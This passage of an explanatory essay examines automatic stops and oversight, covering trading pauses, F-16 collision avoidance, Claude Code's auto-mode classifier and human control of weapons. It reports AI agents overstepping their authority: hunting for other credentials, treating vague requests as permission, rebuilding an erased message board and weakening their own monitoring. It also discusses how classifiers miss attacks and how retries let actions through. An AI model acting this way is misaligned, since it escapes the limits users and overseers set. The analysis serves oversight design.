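The current thresholds date from 2013 and are based on the S&P 500. A fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% threshold stopped the market on four days in March 2020. The 2010 crash would also have crossed that threshold.

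### Do pauses calm a market?

Long before the flash crash, economists disagreed about whether trading pauses help. A pause may give buyers time to notice that a share has become cheap. It may also just postpone the fall, or even cause one if traders hurry to sell before trading stops. Economists call this last possibility the *magnet effect*, because the threshold for a pause seems to pull the price toward it.

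Someone who must raise cash today, for example, might normally wait for a better price when a share has fallen from $100 to $94. But if trading stops for the rest of the day once the price reaches $93, waiting could mean not selling at all. It then makes sense to sell at once, but if many people do, they push the price to $93 and trigger the halt.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies moved by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%. The index fell through both thresholds on the first trading day of the year. On the fourth trading day, it did so within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities dropped the breaker that evening. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so investors who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do so quickly, before trading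 stopped for the day. But investors already had other reasons to sell, so it is hard to know how much of the fall the breaker caused.

Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, studied 195 pauses in single shares on Nasdaq, a US exchange, between 2010 and 2014. They needed to know what would have happened without a pause, so they compared these cases with 1,755 sharp price movements, mostly in the same shares, from before the rule existed. They estimated the effect as

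effect = (change around the pause) − (change around the earlier movements)

If volatility (the size of price swings) rose from 10 to 60 around the pauses and from 10 to 30 around the earlier movements, the effect of the pauses would be 50 − 20 = 30.

The results were mixed. During a pause, traders placed orders against the direction of the price movement, and more than half of these orders were still in place when trading resumed. This helped the market find a stable price. But for around 30 minutes after trading resumed, volatility was about twice as high as after the earlier movements, and the gap between buying and selling prices was about 20% wider for an hour. Volatility was also higher in the half hour before a pause, which is consistent with a magnet effect.

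Hautsch and Horvath's comparison may make the pauses look worse than they were. Under the first version of the rule, a share had to move 10% to trigger a pause, but the comparison included earlier movements of just over 5%. Some of the paused shares may therefore have been in more trouble to begin with.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about pauses on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. They examined the exchange's 500 most valuable companies from 2014 to 2021 and found that pauses reduced volatility, narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, and helped the market find a suitable price.

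Their method relies on a quirk of the Tokyo rules, which set the threshold in yen instead of percentages. If the threshold is 30 yen for shares priced at both 1,000 and 1,400 yen, the 1,000-yen share must move 3% to trigger a pause, but the 1,400-yen share only 2.1%. News that moves both by 2.5% pauses trading only in the 1,400-yen share. Since this difference comes from the rule rather than the news, comparing such shares should isolate the effect of the pause.

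Research by the World Federation of Exchanges also reports benefits and no magnet effect, but the federation's members run these pauses and have an interest in defending them. Kasahara and Yamada, however, cite Chen and colleagues (2024) as recent evidence that an approaching halt can make prices fall faster.

### Why the studies disagree

Hautsch and Horvath compared a market that has pauses with one that doesn't. Kasahara and Yamada compared paused and unpaused shares in a market where every trader knows that a pause is possible. Both could be right. With invented figures for volatility after a sharp price movement:

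| | Volatility |
|---|---|
| No pause rule | 100 |
| Pause rule, but this share doesn't pause | 220 |
| Pause rule, and this share pauses | 200 |

The American method would compare 200 with 100 and show that pauses double volatility, while the Japanese method would compare 200 with 220 and show that they reduce it. In this example, the rule makes traders nervous, but a pause helps once they are. An exchange needs the first comparison to decide whether to introduce pauses, and the second to decide whether to use them more often.

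Kasahara and Yamada prefer to explain the difference by the time periods compared. High-frequency trading and the mix of traders may have changed between the years before the American rule and the years after it, and matching price movements by size doesn't correct for those changes.

The pauses are also very different. Most Tokyo pauses happen at the opening and delay the first trade of the day. They can end as soon as new orders bring the price back into range, and half last three minutes or less. American pauses interrupt trading already under way, normally last the full five minutes, and mostly affect smaller companies.

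Pauses probably also work better for some price falls than others. A pause gives buyers time to arrive if they are only briefly missing, but if the price fell because of bad news, they may not want to buy at that price however long the pause lasts. This would explain why Kasahara and Yamada found smaller benefits for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling too.

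The evidence therefore supports using short pauses to fix gaps in trading, like the one in the E-mini, more than to calm frightened traders.

### Choosing when to stop and how to restart

The trigger should measure something close to the harm. Trading volume was a poor guide on 6 May because it rose while buyers were disappearing. For an AI agent that deletes files, the trigger should measure how much data is lost rather than count commands. If the agent normally deletes five files an hour, a company might set it to stop at 50, but that limit wouldn't catch a single command that deletes a whole database.

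A sensitive trigger catches more problems but interrupts more ordinary work. Nasdaq had 400 pauses in nearly three years under the original 10% rule, and 1,113 in the first 15 months of limit up-limit down. That is about six times as many per month, although the new rule also covered more shares. Hautsch and Horvath think pauses also increased because the average price used to set the bands adjusts slowly.

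The right length for a pause depends on who or what has to respond. Hautsch and Horvath found that orders adjusted soon after a pause began, and concluded that having a pause matters more than how long it lasts. The Tokyo Stock Exchange does not fix the length in advance. On 13 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, orders for Toyota shares would have matched at 5,850 yen at 9:00. The exchange delayed the opening and widened the permitted price range every three minutes. Trading began at 9:09 at 5,926 yen, because buyers had raised the price.

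An automatic restart makes sense if the problem is likely to go away by itself, such as a shortage of buyers in a market. It is much less suitable for a faulty program, because the fault will still be there five seconds later. If Knight's router had paused for five seconds after every $2 million of unwanted positions, it would still have built up about $930 million of them in 45 minutes. A faulty program should stay off until somebody has found the fault. Similarly, Claude Code's automatic mode goes back to asking the user after several blocked actions.

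A stop also has to cover every route to the same harm. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture, orders went to other exchanges. When OpenAI erased its agents' message board in July 2026, the agents built a new one three days later. US rules now stop trading in a share everywhere at once, but Durkin objects that if trading in several large companies stops while futures on an index that includes them continue to trade, nobody knows exactly what the index is worth. He recommends common rules for closely linked markets.

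### What a person can do in five seconds

Five seconds is almost twice a driver's average takeover time, so a trader watching the screen could notice the pause and press a button that cancels all the firm's orders. The trader would not have time to find out why the price had fallen. Durkin described the E-mini pause as time for participants to react, but programs probably benefited most. The Singapore trading system mentioned earlier could respond to orders more than 50,000 times in a row in five seconds.

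People therefore exercised policy-level oversight before the pause, rather than control over the trades during it. CME's staff chose the 6 points and the five seconds, and trading firms decided what their programs should do in a pause.

A five-minute pause gives a person time to check the news and call a colleague about one share, but it is far less useful if hundreds of shares stop together. Nearly all of the 500 companies in the Tokyo study had a pause at the opening on 13 March 2020. In a five-minute pause, a trader responsible for 100 of them would have had three seconds for each. The firms that went back to manual trading on 6 May 2010 had the same difficulty because volume had risen almost tenfold, and their staff could handle only some of the shares they normally traded.

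A pause gives people time to respond, but stopping everything at once can leave them with too many tasks to review. A company with 50 AI agents might therefore stop only those that use a faulty tool, or rank the stopped tasks so that staff begin with the most urgent.

### When stopping is dangerous

The stock market lost its buyers on 6 May partly because so many firms had automatic stops. Other systems can also do harm by stopping, and a designer has to weigh this against the harm of carrying on. If stopping costs S whether or not anything is wrong, it is worthwhile when

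p × H > S

where p is the chance that the system is faulty and H is the harm it would do if it were faulty and kept running.

For a missile battery, S changes from minute to minute. Suppose a warning means there is a 5% chance of a fault that would destroy an aircraft with two people on board. Carrying on would then cause an average of 0.1 deaths. If a missile that would kill 100 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving during the shutdown, stopping would cause an average of 0.01 deaths, so the battery should stop. During an attack, that chance might be 50%, and stopping would cause an average of 50 deaths, so the battery should keep running despite the same warning. An enemy could also exploit a fixed trigger for shutdown, just as it could exploit fixed conditions for firing.

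A battery can also stop partially. It could switch from automatic to semi-automatic mode, in which it launches only when the crew authorises it, or it could stop engaging one doubtful type of target and continue to fire at others. Commanders in 2003 could have switched to semi-automatic mode, but they put every launcher on standby instead.

Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task can leave the systems it was changing in a broken state. For example, an agent might be moving a shop's 100,000 customer records to a new database and deleting each old record after copying it. If an automatic stop cuts it off after 60,000 records, the new database holds those 60,000 and the old one holds the other 40,000, so the shop's website can't find all its customers in either. Restarting the agent from the beginning might create duplicates, and leaving it off keeps the shop closed.

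The danger comes mostly from how the agent does the task. If it copies everything first and deletes nothing until somebody has checked the copy, the shop can keep using the old database and the agent can stop at any point. If a task doesn't allow this, the agent can work in batches of 1,000 records, with software that either completes a batch or undoes it. A stop then takes effect between batches, and a log records where to resume.

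Finishing a batch adds to the delay in stopping. If a batch takes 20 seconds and the agent is corrupting records, it may damage up to 1,000 more before it stops. The company may want two stops, one that waits for the end of the batch and one that cuts the agent off immediately. The company also needs somebody on call, because an agent that stops safely at 2 a.m. may still leave the shop unable to take orders until a person restarts the work.

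## Using software to review actions before they take effect

A machine reviewer, such as Claude Code's classifier, can block another system's actions before they take effect. It can work as fast as the system it checks, so it helps when actions are too fast or too numerous for people to review. People write its rules and decide the cases it refers to them.

How much engineers can rely on software to review actions depends on how precisely they can define a dangerous action. They can calculate when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, but whether an AI agent should delete a file depends on what the user wanted, which nobody can calculate.

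### A simple guard with a safe fallback

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes *runtime assurance*, a method for cases where engineers can calculate the effects of an action. The main controller operates the system. It may be a person, a complicated program or a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. A monitor predicts where its commands would lead, and if the result would be dangerous, a backup controller takes over and carries out a simple, well-tested manoeuvre. A system that switches completely from one controller to the other has a *Simplex architecture*.

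The monitor has to look ahead, because a car that hasn't hit a wall yet may already be too close to stop. A car can still stop in time if

v² ≤ 2ad

where v is its speed, a is how quickly the brakes slow it and d is the distance to the wall. At 80 km/h, with brakes that slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, it needs 35.3 metres.

Suppose the wall is 38 metres away and the monitor checks every tenth of a second, during which the car travels 2.2 metres. If the main controller keeps going for one more step, the car will be 35.8 metres from the wall and can still stop, so the monitor allows it. Another step would leave only 33.6 metres, too little to stop in, so the monitor brakes at 35.8 metres and the car stops half a metre from the wall.

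The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller chooses its actions, so a company can replace the driving program without verifying the monitor again. But the guarantee fails if the calculation behind it is wrong. On a wet road, for example, 35.3 metres would be too short. The method also needs a fallback that is always safe, such as stopping a car or flying an aircraft in a circle.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

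The US Air Force began installing its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters in 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, flying into the ground caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, often because the pilot was disoriented or had passed out. Engineers had already tried six warning systems without changing the accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and the systems often sounded so early that other pilots ignored them or switched them off.

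The new system uses a digital map of the terrain. It constantly calculates the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. If that path would come within a safety margin of the ground, the computer carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

To decide when the system should act, researchers asked pilots to dive toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots usually pulled up at least 1.5 seconds before the last moment when recovery was possible. A system that waits longer than they do will rarely interrupt an attentive pilot. The designers had it act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left, when a pilot can no longer recover without help.

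Hobbs and colleagues list the designers' priorities for the collision-avoidance system, in order, as doing no harm, not interfering and preventing collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots do so.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dived from more than 17,000 feet. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. The jet's automatic system took over around the third call and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Two more F-16 pilots passed out over Nevada in 2020. They woke up during the automatic pull-up and helped with it, but the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science (*Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*) that their own actions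 would have come too late.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. What counts as a save isn't always clear. EurAsian Times reports that the Safety Center counts three incidents involving F-22 fighters, which have a different version of the system, but that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts only one. The laboratory also says the system could prevent 98% of such crashes, an estimate based on comparing the design with past accidents, not a measured success rate.

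Unwanted activations seem to be rare on the F-16. *In the Seat With AGCAS* (Jaros, 2016) reports that a test squadron had three in 1,000 flight hours. This figure is one squadron pilot's recollection, and the same pilot mentioned complaints from others about activations during attacks on ground targets.

The team that tested an early version of the system let pilots override it at any time, as the pilots had wanted. A member of that team, quoted by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, said that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. Giving pilots the final say therefore weakened the protection. The F-16 system still lets pilots interrupt a pull-up, which allows them to correct a computer error but is dangerous if they are the ones who are wrong.

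*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that avoids the sudden switch between pilot and computer. The software blends the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a modified F-16 always stayed within its limits on altitude, area and acceleration, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The same software could supervise an AI pilot, although a person was flying in these tests.

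### How Claude Code's auto mode works

A coding agent's fallback is usually not to take the action, but recognising when to use it is hard. Deleting a folder may be exactly what the user asked for, whereas flying a plane into the ground is a disaster whatever the pilot intended.

Claude Code's automatic mode, or auto mode, gives this job to its classifier, which is itself an AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the process:

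1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do commands that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them in the project's version history.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the quick check blocks an action, the classifier considers it again, this time reasoning step by step before it decides.
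5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, until it reaches the limit of three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Claude Code then returns to manual approval, or ends the session if no user is present.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. This prevents the agent's explanations from biasing the classifier toward approval, and keeps out instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. However, the classifier sometimes lacks context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or guessed it.

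The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it to outsiders, weakening security, using untrusted code or passwords the agent happens to find, and bypassing other people's reviews. In one of Anthropic's examples, which resembles the PocketOS case, an agent gets a login error and starts searching through files for another access key. The classifier blocks the search because the user never authorised it.

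A sufficiently specific request from a user can normally justify an action that would otherwise break a rule. A request to "clean up old branches" isn't specific enough to authorise an agent to delete shared copies of the code from a server. No request can override the outright prohibitions, such as the one on sending out passwords.

The classifier also checks the instructions when one agent gives work to another. Otherwise the second agent's task would look like a user's request, even if the first agent had invented it.

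### What the tests found

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its staff, on 52 real actions in which agents had overstepped, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders:

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overstepping allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

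The second check prevents most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is also uncertain because it represents only nine of 52 actions. The true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that somebody had refused or that staff later flagged, so it omits mistakes that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier might treat that vague request as permission for the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

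Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

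This difference may be real, but the sample can't establish it. Suppose 10 out of every 10,000 sessions do serious harm in both modes. If the safety systems flag 159 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 417 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions are harmful, even though the modes are equally dangerous. Auto mode might well have more harmless sessions flagged, for instance if a blocked command looks suspicious in the record. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

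Outside testers provided better evidence. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared with Anthropic some that had got past the classifier. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including those shared with Anthropic, misses fell from 12% to 7%. If the classifier had originally missed 12% of the unseen attacks too, it would now miss about 8%, which would mean that most of the improvement carried over to new attacks.

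Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could make agents do something harmful. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Claude models ran without permission checks, so the test could show little benefit from auto mode. The results for OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, are better evidence about machine reviewers in general. Attacks on Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of more than two thirds. Anthropic commissioned this evaluation, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

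### Rare dangers among many harmless actions

Even a small error rate matters if an agent takes enough actions. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. If the classifier catches 89% of the dangerous ones, as it did in Anthropic's tester study, it lets 11 through. If it also blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, it raises about 4,000 false alarms. (These two rates come from different tests, so the combination is only an illustration.)

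The share of blocked actions that are really dangerous is

r × c / (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of all actions that are dangerous, c is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here it is 89 out of 4,089, or about one in 46. The classifier isn't especially inaccurate. Dangerous actions are just so rare that false alarms greatly outnumber them.

If the company has a person review every blocked action, at 20 seconds each, the reviews take 23 hours. Reviewing all million actions would take more than 5,500 hours. The quick check alone would produce about 85,000 false alarms and require 470 hours of reviews, so the second check is worth having even though it misses more.

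Auto mode avoids most of these reviews by returning blocked actions to the agent. A false alarm then usually leads to another attempt by the agent instead of a review by a person. But repeated attempts also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. If the classifier has an independent 11% chance of missing each version of a dangerous action, the chance that at least one gets through is 30% after three attempts and 90% after 20. Real decisions about similar actions won't be independent, but the risk from repeated attempts is a good reason to involve a person after a few blocks in a row.

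The acceptable balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift, whose doors should reopen whenever they might be about to close on somebody, since passengers can take the stairs. A false alarm in a fighter jet, however, can ruin a mission.

### Shared blind spots

A reviewer is most useful if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the system it checks. The F-16's computer can't become dizzy or pass out, as a pilot can. In auto mode, however, the agent and the classifier that checks its actions are both Claude models. If similar training has taught both to treat a vague request as permission, the agent will do something the user didn't authorize and the classifier will approve it.

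Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. The classifier missed 17% of the agents' real overstepping, but only 5.7% of the artificial data leaks. But the real cases may have been harder to classify, since many depended on what the user had meant.

Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier should help, because the classifier then has to reach its own conclusion. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of the agent's actions, the classifier did worse on the real cases. A company could also use a model from another developer, although models trained on much the same text may share some mistakes. Limits that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as cutting the agent off from the live database, are more independent of the agent.

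### New conditions

A reviewer that works well in one setting may fail in another. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the ground-collision system designed for light aircraft. It protected the aircraft in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. They also ran it on recordings of 8,241 flights by Cessna 172s, small aircraft widely used for flight training. The system would have activated 6,757 times in about 3,377 hours, or twice an hour. That is more than 600 times the rate that the F-16 test pilot remembered.

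Many of these activations came while pilots were practising landings, when the aircraft was supposed to approach the ground. The researchers had already set the system to ignore areas around runways, which in an earlier test raised the share of flights without an activation from 40% to 66%. But many aircraft flew low just outside those areas. The system's high protection rate did not reflect this problem, because the simulations tested only whether the system could prevent a crash.

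Coding agents also work in different companies' systems, and a command that is harmless on one company's test server may delete customer records at another company that uses the same name for its live server. By default, the classifier trusts only the project the user is working on, but users can list other systems that belong to them. This reduces the problem only if they keep the list up to date. Before relying on the classifier to review agents' use of a new tool, a company should therefore test it on both dangerous and ordinary actions with that tool.

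### People who stop looking

People may take more risks if they think a machine will save them. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots and found that their trust depended mainly on the system's ability to avoid false alarms. The F-16's display shows two arrows that move toward each other as an automatic pull-up approaches. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground, but they didn't measure whether any pilots did.

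Auto mode might lead users to take more risks, such as giving an agent access to a live system because they expect the classifier to catch anything bad. But Anthropic's testers approved almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier did, so agents would have to attempt almost eight times as many in auto mode for the same number to get through. The extra risk-taking probably won't cancel out the benefit for a user who normally approves commands without reading them.

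Replacing a careful human reviewer with Claude Code's auto mode could let more dangerous commands through. If the reviewer would have refused 95% of dangerous commands, auto mode more than doubles the number that get through, even if the agent's tasks stay the same. Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be a step backward for users who review commands carefully. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the feature only in isolated environments.

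Reviewers may also stop paying attention to the cases that the classifier refers to them. If only one in 46 is dangerous, they can easily get into the habit of approving. A company can reduce this risk by sending reviewers only the blocked actions that would do the most harm, along with the classifier's reason. It can refuse the rest and let the agent find another way.

### Who checks the checker?

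A machine reviewer can break down, and an agent may be able to interfere with it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened their own monitoring.

The F-16's collision system checks the information it depends on, because a faulty navigation sensor could otherwise make the jet roll upside down and pull toward the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe two common checks for such systems. Each component regularly sends a signal that it is still working, and the software rejects readings outside a plausible range. If a component it needs has failed, the F-16's system won't take over, leaving the pilot without its protection.

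An AI agent needs the opposite default. If the classifier stops responding, nobody else is checking the agent's actions, so the agent should pause.

Auto mode's rules forbid the agent from switching off logging or changing its own permissions, but the same classifier enforces these rules and may miss a violation. It is safer to run the reviewer under a separate account that the agent can't change, with separate software that refuses any action the reviewer hasn't approved. That software only has to check for an approval, so it can be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

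People also need to check whether the classifier is getting worse. A company could test it on 100 known dangerous actions a day, without letting any of them run. A classifier with an 89% catch rate would normally block between 83 and 95 of them. A fall to 80% would show up within a few days, but a fall to 87% could take about three weeks to detect. The company would have to keep adding new kinds of dangerous action, because a classifier can keep catching every old example while missing new ones.

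## Testing whether human control is meaningful

The most developed standards for judging whether human control is meaningful come from the debate about autonomous weapons. The main dispute in that debate is whether people must exercise control during each attack or can do so beforehand.

### Control over each attack

Roff and Moyes base Article 36's demand for human control over individual attacks on the law of war, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to protect civilians. They infer that people must judge each attack separately, at a low level of command, so a general's approval of a whole campaign is not enough. A weapon that finishes one attack must therefore wait for a person's order before starting another.

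This standard is looser than requiring a person to approve every shot, because a single attack can involve many shots at several targets. Roff and Moyes also accept some systems that act faster than people can, if a person, a process or another system can intervene in time. The commander must still know how the weapon will behave and what is in the area, and someone must be accountable for the result.

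Requiring human control over each "attack" is a weak test because the law sets no maximum size or duration for an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* describes the Harpy NG, an Israeli munition that can circle over an area for up to nine hours and strike any enemy radar it finds. Suppose a commander checks the area and launches one at 6 a.m., the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a school at noon, and the munition strikes it at 2 p.m. If the whole flight counts as one attack, a person controlled the attack, even though the commander's information was eight hours old when the munition struck.

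Roff and Moyes argue that the requirement of human control should stop armies from stretching the word "attack" to cover wider areas or longer periods, because commanders are then less able to predict the outcome. This favors tighter limits, but an army still has to decide what they are. If conditions in an area can change within 30 minutes, for instance, it could require a new order every 30 minutes.

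### How much a veto is worth

Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ranks human control on a scale of five levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini use almost the same scale but reach different verdicts:

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack. | Ideal | Normal requirement |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses. | Acceptable with enough time to think | Normal requirement |
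| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it. | Unacceptable | Possible for targets planned in advance, or in places without civilians |
| 4 | Software attacks unless a person vetoes it. | Unacceptable | Possible only for defence against objects such as missiles |
| 5 | Software attacks with no further human involvement. | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, except within extremely narrow limits of space and time |

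A person at level 3 is in the loop, and a person at level 4 is on the loop. Sharkey rejects both for psychological reasons. People who are short of time rely on fast, automatic judgement, which settles on one interpretation and ignores missing evidence. For example, they may mistake a man firing a rifle for an enemy when he is shooting at a wolf that is hunting his goats. Sharkey also cites an experiment by Cummings in which people supervised Tomahawk missiles and, at level 3, were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong.

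Sharkey thinks having little time to veto an attack makes this worse. The attack also goes ahead if the person is still unsure, which undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians.

Missile-defence crews would often not have time to meet Sharkey's standard before the missile landed. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore require people to choose every target unless governments have agreed on a lower level of control for a particular weapon and use. In their example of such an agreement, human control can be limited to a veto if the weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured environment, meaning one with few surprises.

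The condition about the environment matters because a weapon doesn't always hit what its designers intended. In 2003, Patriot was defending against missiles over Iraq, but the sky was full of friendly aircraft, and it shot down two of them. Under a strict reading of the rule, commanders would have had to approve each launch, and some approvals would have come too late. Even with the exception, therefore, governments still face the same hard choice when they define a structured environment.

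Amoroso and Tamburrini don't extend the exception to offensive weapons. They expect these to become so fast that a person with a veto would have only the illusion of control.

### Control before the machine starts

The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work for a target that planners already know, such as a bridge. But if the weapon looks for targets after launch, nobody can protect civilians who arrive in the meantime. Britain's Royal Air Force faced this problem with Brimstone, a missile that could search for targets inside an area chosen by its operator. An early version worked only this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The air force had it modified so that a person could select the target with a laser.

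M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that people can exercise meaningful control during combat. Her 2019 article in Technology and Society, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describes two American mistakes. In 1994, fighter pilots over Iraq misidentified two US Army helicopters and killed all 26 people on board. In 1999, a guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong coordinates, and three people died. A pilot watching the bomb fall would probably not have noticed the error, but a better review of the target could have caught it days earlier.

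Cummings therefore proposes "meaningful human certification", in which a senior person would certify that a target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it remains so. Separately, the manufacturer and the military would have to prove that the weapon identifies targets and follows the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances. In 2019 she thought the Tomahawk already met this standard for well-mapped buildings, but weapons that use machine learning to recognise moving targets did not. Until they do, she wants people to identify those targets.

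Cummings acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that engineers don't know how to certify such systems. Even running enough tests is hard. To be 95% confident that a system makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 cases without a mistake, because 0.999^3000 is about 5%. To keep friendly aircraft to 1% of its engagements in Iraq, Patriot would have needed an error rate below one in 450,000 friendly flights. Showing that with the same confidence would take about 1.35 million flights without a mistake, or 33 times as many as the coalition flew. Simulations can supply that many cases, but someone still has to show that they resemble the next war.

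Cummings replies that manufacturers and armies should bear the burden of proof, so an autonomous offensive weapon that nobody can certify would stay out of use. This works for a new weapon but is harder to accept for a missile defence system that soldiers already depend on.

*The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, by Heller, supports certification and goes further in defending autonomous weapons. Heller argues that critics compare them with an ideal soldier who doesn't exist. In one experiment he cites, naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions and neglected the reliability of their sources. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees.

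People supervising a machine may also trust it too much or too little. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after ignoring information from their Aegis system that the plane was climbing. People who program a weapon or decide to activate it, by contrast, can usually think calmly before the battle. Heller concludes that removing people from decisions during combat would eventually save lives.

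Amoroso and Tamburrini object that a weapon could make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average and still make some that any person would have caught. For example, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches. Heller answers that a supervisor who trusts the machine won't catch those mistakes either. The testers' refusal of only 13.6% of dangerous commands supports Heller's view, although they were reviewing a coding agent's actions, not attacks.

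Heller's conclusion still depends on a forecast that autonomous weapons will come to obey the law of war better than soldiers do. People can also make mistakes when they plan calmly. Those who wrote Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were not under fire, but they still made the criteria too broad.

A mistake in software can also affect every weapon that uses it. Suppose 100 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of mistaking a bus for a tank. On average, one of them will do so, and there is almost no chance that all 100 will. If 100 weapons share a program that has a 1% chance of containing a fault that causes this mistake, the average is also one mistake, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 weapons will make it.

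### Control without anyone watching

Some philosophers give less weight to whether a person is present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two other conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

Under the *tracking* condition, a system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. Correct results don't prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It got the answers right by checking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photos, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, an AI agent that never deletes customer records in tests may be avoiding a particular folder name, and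 may delete the same records if somebody renames the folder.

The *tracing* condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must have "a proper moral understanding", a phrase quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians that applies the theory to medical software. The person doesn't have to be in control at the moment of harm. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to prevent a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

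By this standard, an F-16 could be under meaningful human control while its pilot is unconscious. The automatic pull-up serves the pilot's goal of avoiding the ground, and its designers understood when it would activate. A person who approves every request without reading it may have less control, despite being in the loop.

One objection is that people's reasons conflict. A shop may want its agent to refuse as many refunds as possible, while the customer has a legal right to one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to respond to designers' or lawmakers' reasons instead of its operator's, and they concede that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. If responding to any of these people's reasons is enough, almost any machine might pass the test.

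They reply that deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral question, and that people who accept the theory can still disagree about it. The theory is therefore incomplete but still useful. If the shop states in advance that a customer's legal right comes first, a tester can give the agent two cases that differ only in that right and see whether its decision changes.

### Does a general rule count as a decision?

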